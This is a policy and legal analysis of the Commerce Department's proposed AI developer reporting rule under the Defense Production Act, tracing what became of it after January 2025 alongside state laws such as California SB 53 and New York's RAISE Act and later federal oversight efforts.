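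Mehra had a better case on political significance. State legislators introduced 694 bills on AI in 2024, which suggests that the public and its representatives cared about the subject. But those bills covered many kinds of AI policy, while BIS wanted information from perhaps 15 companies. She also acknowledged that courts apply the major questions doctrine less readily where a statute supports the president's own powers over foreign affairs. A court would probably not have treated the rule as a major question, although its novelty would have given the challengers an argument.

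Ward adds that, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. He applies this to the Commerce Department's rules on priority contracts. Judges reviewing the AI rule would likewise have decided for themselves what section 705 covers, though they would still have had to respect the discretion it grants the president.

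In a related constitutional argument, Chilson wrote that the president could not regulate AI while Congress was considering dozens of bills on it. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution replied at the hearing that Biden had invoked the Act because Congress had failed to legislate. Neither point decides the legal question, because a pending bill does not cancel a power that Congress has already granted, and delay in Congress does not give the president new powers.

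### Who could have gone to court

A plaintiff suing over a federal rule normally has to show that the rule causes it a concrete injury. A policy group that trains no models would have struggled to show this. Bullock therefore thought any lawsuit would probably have to come from a developer subject to the rule. None of the developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting itself, so he considered a challenge unlikely.

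NetChoice might have been able to sue, because federal courts allow an association to sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could sue in its own right. It would have needed a member above the rule's reporting thresholds, most plausibly Amazon, Google or Meta.

A company could also have refused to answer and disputed BIS's authority when the agency asked a court to enforce its subpoena. But it could have faced criminal penalties if it lost, and a company that already shared similar information voluntarily had little reason to take that risk. LawAI knew of no lawsuit over the order's reporting requirements by July 2024, about six months after BIS sent out its first survey.

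Earlier cases would have given a court little guidance. Baker found that most of the leading decisions on the Act dated from the 1950s, apart from those on foreign takeovers. He expected challenges to AI reporting under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments as well as under the Act itself, but did not say whether they would succeed. Bullock was too confident when he wrote that the early criticisms were "not legally sound", because there was so little precedent. His reading of section 705 is more convincing, but the rule's indefinite duration and open-ended questions gave a challenger reasonable arguments.

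No court ruled on the proposed rule, because BIS never made it final. In October 2024, Bullock expected the agency to adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration scrapped it.

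## What became of the rule after January 2025

BIS did not finish the rule in the 101 days between the comment deadline and the change of president. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked dozens of Biden's executive actions, including Executive Order 14110, according to NetChoice's *Comment for the Record* (2025), filed that October. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told his advisers to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, or propose to do so.

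Neither order named the BIS proposal, and the revocation did not cancel it automatically. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reproduces the proposed text, which cites three sources of authority: the DPA, the 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under it, and Biden's order. Trump revoked only the third. BIS could in theory have finished the rule under the other two, but it no longer had an instruction to do so and would have been acting against the new president's policy.

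### The proposal's formal status

BIS never issued a final rule, and web searches have turned up no notice withdrawing the proposal. The best evidence of its later status is the regulatory agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of pending rules. The spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), which appeared more than seven months after the revocation. That heading covers rules whose next formal step would be a final version. The entry was not new, so BIS may have carried it over from an earlier agenda without planning to act on it.

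The rule did not appear to be part of BIS's plans for the 2026 fiscal year. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, BIS named three important actions, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. It also planned to amend the group of regulations that includes its industrial base surveys, where the AI rule would have gone, but the only example it gave was the copper measure.

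Summaries of the agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg do not show whether BIS withdrew the AI reporting rule. The firm's 2026 summary listed several withdrawn BIS proposals, including one on brain-computer interfaces, but not the AI rule. However, the firm covers only rules that affect international trade, and it had also left the AI rule out of its summary of the spring 2025 agenda, when the rule was certainly pending.

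"Dormant" is therefore a safer description than "withdrawn". The difference doesn't affect companies now, because a proposal has no legal force. A future administration could try to revive an open proposal, but it would have to justify thresholds and burden estimates from 2024 and would probably need to ask for comments again.

BIS could also send AI developers another one-off survey without reviving the rule, like the one it sent in January 2024, before it proposed the rule. In *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, from August 2025, BIS sought to extend its approval for ordinary industrial base surveys. It expected 28,000 respondents to spend an average of 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours in total. The 5,000 hours it had estimated for AI reporting would have added less than 2 percent to that, though each AI company would have spent at least 30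 times as long as the average respondent.

### The AI Diffusion Rule was a separate measure

The reporting proposal is easy to confuse with the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that BIS published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, that rule required licenses to send advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models to other countries. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has settled the final version. Most companies had until May 15 to comply.

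The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, but left its text in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricted the use of overseas data centers by companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS wrote that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

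The Diffusion Rule and the reporting proposal had separate entries on the 2025 agenda and separate identification numbers, so the November rescission did not end the reporting proposal. BIS needed a new rule to remove the Diffusion Rule from its regulations, but not to drop section 702.7, which it had never added.

### Whether NetChoice's comment made a difference

No evidence has turned up that officials cited NetChoice's comment or adopted its arguments when they abandoned Biden's approach. The change of president is enough to explain the outcome. The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, two months before BIS proposed the rule and three months before NetChoice objected to it.

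The White House gave a reason that resembles one of NetChoice's objections. In a January 23, 2025 fact sheet, which NetChoice later quoted, it accused the Biden administration of "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development. But many Republicans and free-market groups had been making that complaint since 2023, so the similarity is not evidence that NetChoice in particular influenced the White House.

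The comments as a whole may have slowed BIS down, but even this is uncertain. BIS issued the much more complicated Diffusion Rule in the same period, which suggests that it may have put export controls first.

NetChoice did not claim credit either. The two long submissions on AI policy that it filed with the White House in 2025 do not mention the reporting proposal.

### NetChoice's filings in 2025 and 2026

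The first submission, NetChoice's *Comment for the Record* (March 14, 2025), listed requests for Trump's planned AI Action Plan. NetChoice asked him to replace Biden's separate order on building data centers, settle antitrust cases against large technology companies, and reverse new paperwork requirements for mergers. Its general principle was "permissionless innovation", under which companies may experiment by default and the government deals with problems later.

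NetChoice also agreed with Trump that competition from China had created "an emergency" related to AI. This conflicts with Chilson's claim, in his attack on Biden's order, that there was no emergency.

By October, the White House was asking which federal rules hindered AI, and NetChoice answered with a list of "lingering" Biden-era policies. It warned that such policies cause uncertainty "even if dormant and unenforced", and that future administrations could revive them. The BIS proposal fits this description well. NetChoice went through Biden's order section by section and listed even reports that agencies had long since finished, but it left out the reporting requirements in section 4.2. It said the list was incomplete, so the omission may mean only that it considered the proposal dead.

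NetChoice's evidence about regulatory burden was still thin. Its main figure, that European start-ups attribute 45 percent of their technology costs to compliance, came from a study by the consultancy Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is a NetChoice member. NetChoice also quoted a law firm's description of a California bill to show that states were building on federal guidance, but the governor had vetoed that bill a year earlier.

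#### National rules in place of state laws

NetChoice had shifted its attention from federal agencies to the states. In March 2025 it asked for a national law to override state data privacy laws. In October it made a similar argument about AI, warning of a "50-state patchwork" and supporting a "light-touch national framework". When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December, NetChoice applauded and called the federal government "the appropriate regulator" for AI tools.

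NetChoice was more cautious about how the federal government should override state AI laws. Trump's December order had told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law displaces state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. In a July 31, 2026 reply to the commission's draft, NetChoice (2026) argued that a policy statement cannot override a state law. It said that Congress had not expressly given the FTC that power, that the commission "cannot manufacture legal authority by simple decree", and that judges would decide the question for themselves under *Loper Bright*. NetChoice added that the Justice Department had avoided this theory when it joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, relying on constitutional arguments instead.

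In the FTC filing, NetChoice questioned the agency's authority even though it liked the agency's goal, so its 2024 objection to the BIS rule looks less like simple hostility to Biden. Its members still had a practical interest in the FTC argument, because a company that relied on a weak federal statement could later lose in state court.

NetChoice also urged the FTC to use its existing power to collect information from companies, including by demanding special reports, and to advise Congress on a national standard. It wanted the commission to document how conflicting state laws burden developers. So it did not oppose all compulsory reports. It presumably saw a difference between a study to help Congress and a permanent reporting system, but BIS could have answered that section 705 also expressly authorizes mandatory reports.

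NetChoice's membership had also changed by then. The FTC filing describes xAI as a member, so the association now represented two companies whose main business was training large models, OpenAI and xAI.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The reach of the Defense Production Act came into question again in February 2026, in a dispute unrelated to reporting. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract that barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he threatened to use the Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

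The next day, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* how this differed from what Biden had done. Biden had used the information-gathering power in Title VII, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government direct what companies do.

Under Title I, the government can put its own orders first, require a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on conditions the president chooses. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

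Rozenshtein thought the answer depended on whether the Pentagon wanted an existing product or a new one. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the model was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service and that it offered nobody an unrestricted version. The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considered the question open but thought the broad wording on allocation might favor the government.

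An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result would look like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could invoke the major questions doctrine and argue that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech.

Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of the Act "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. It makes it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but it does not make every demand lawful. Hegseth's threat suggests that officials in a Republican administration also thought the Act could apply to an AI company, which weakens the broad claim that AI falls outside it. But the threat does not show that the BIS rule was lawful, because the Pentagon was already a customer for Claude, whereas BIS wanted reports on models that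 the military might never buy.

Rozenshtein also pointed out that Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirements "overreach", although Title I orders are far more coercive. He added that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone persuaded the company to change its terms. Similarly, a developer may answer doubtful questions under a reporting rule to avoid a fight with the government.

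Congress had most recently extended the Act through September 2026, according to Rozenshtein. Even without another extension, section 705 would remain in force until September 2028.

### Reporting under state law

While the federal proposal was dormant, two large states passed their own requirements. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that New York had opened registration for large developers. New York legislators had rewritten the act after first passing it, and the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes the new version's aim as "more transparency".

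| | BIS proposal | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Safety practices | Confidential answers to BIS | Published framework | Published framework |
| Planned training runs | Notice for the next six months | No notice | No notice |
| Large computing clusters | Notice to BIS | Not covered | Not covered |
| Serious safety incidents | No separate deadline | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

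California's law keeps the BIS proposal's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This requirement is the closest surviving equivalent of BIS's quarterly schedule, but it is much narrower than BIS's open-ended set of questions.

BIS's proposed rule and the state laws differ mainly in who gets the information. BIS wanted confidential details for its own use, while the states make developers publish their general safety practices. Outsiders can use those publications to compare companies, but the government, including defense officials, would learn little from them about planned training runs or what models American companies will have in six months.

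The state laws also address some of the criticisms commenters made of BIS's proposal. New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company would not become subject to them just because computing got cheaper. Both states set deadlines for reporting incidents, similar to those the Future of Life Institute wanted for reporting unexpected capabilities. California's law protects whistleblowers, which partly meets the institute's request for a confidential channel for employees.

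Large developers avoided BIS's questions but gained public duties in at least two states, with different deadlines for the same incident. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. BIS's survey regulations capped fines at $10,000 but also allowed a prison sentence. NetChoice's complaint about a patchwork has some basis, but the two laws are similar enough that a developer could probably use one published framework for both.

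### Federal review of new models

The Trump administration moved back toward federal oversight in 2026, at first by voluntary means. On June 2, Trump signed an order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that directed agencies to work with leading developers on testing advanced models. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* (2026) contrasts the order with his earlier "laissez-faire approach".

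A month later, the government was in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary standards for releasing new models, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Štandard's *US Tightens Rules for Advanced AI Releases* (2026). Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad. An announcement was possible within a week, but on July 2 the two sides were still negotiating.

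This framework would go further than the BIS proposal in that it concerns the release of a model. But it is voluntary, so a company could decline to join, at least formally. NetChoice argued in October 2025 that calling the commitments companies made under Biden "voluntary" ignored the government's "enormous leverage" over those companies. The same criticism applies to a voluntary framework under Trump, particularly after the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic.

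ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two models offline in mid-2026 after BIS issued an export directive, and that the Commerce Department reversed course weeks later. BIS could evidently use export controls to disrupt a model's release without the DPA.

Some officials were considering a more permanent system. On July 17, Bloomberg News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent body to vet the safety of AI models, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The body would resemble FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision.

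Members of Congress were also working on mandatory disclosure. In April, Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) described a bipartisan bill that would make the largest developers publish information about how they train their models. Companies had asked for a single federal standard in place of several state ones. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of House members introduced a broader bill on July 23 that included risk-management frameworks and independent audits. Its requirements would vary by developer size.

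The bill closest to the BIS proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June. It would require certain developers to report AI incidents to the Secretary of Commerce and give the Secretary express authority to collect the reports. Developers could still object to the work involved, but they could no longer argue that the department was reading a 1950 law too broadly.
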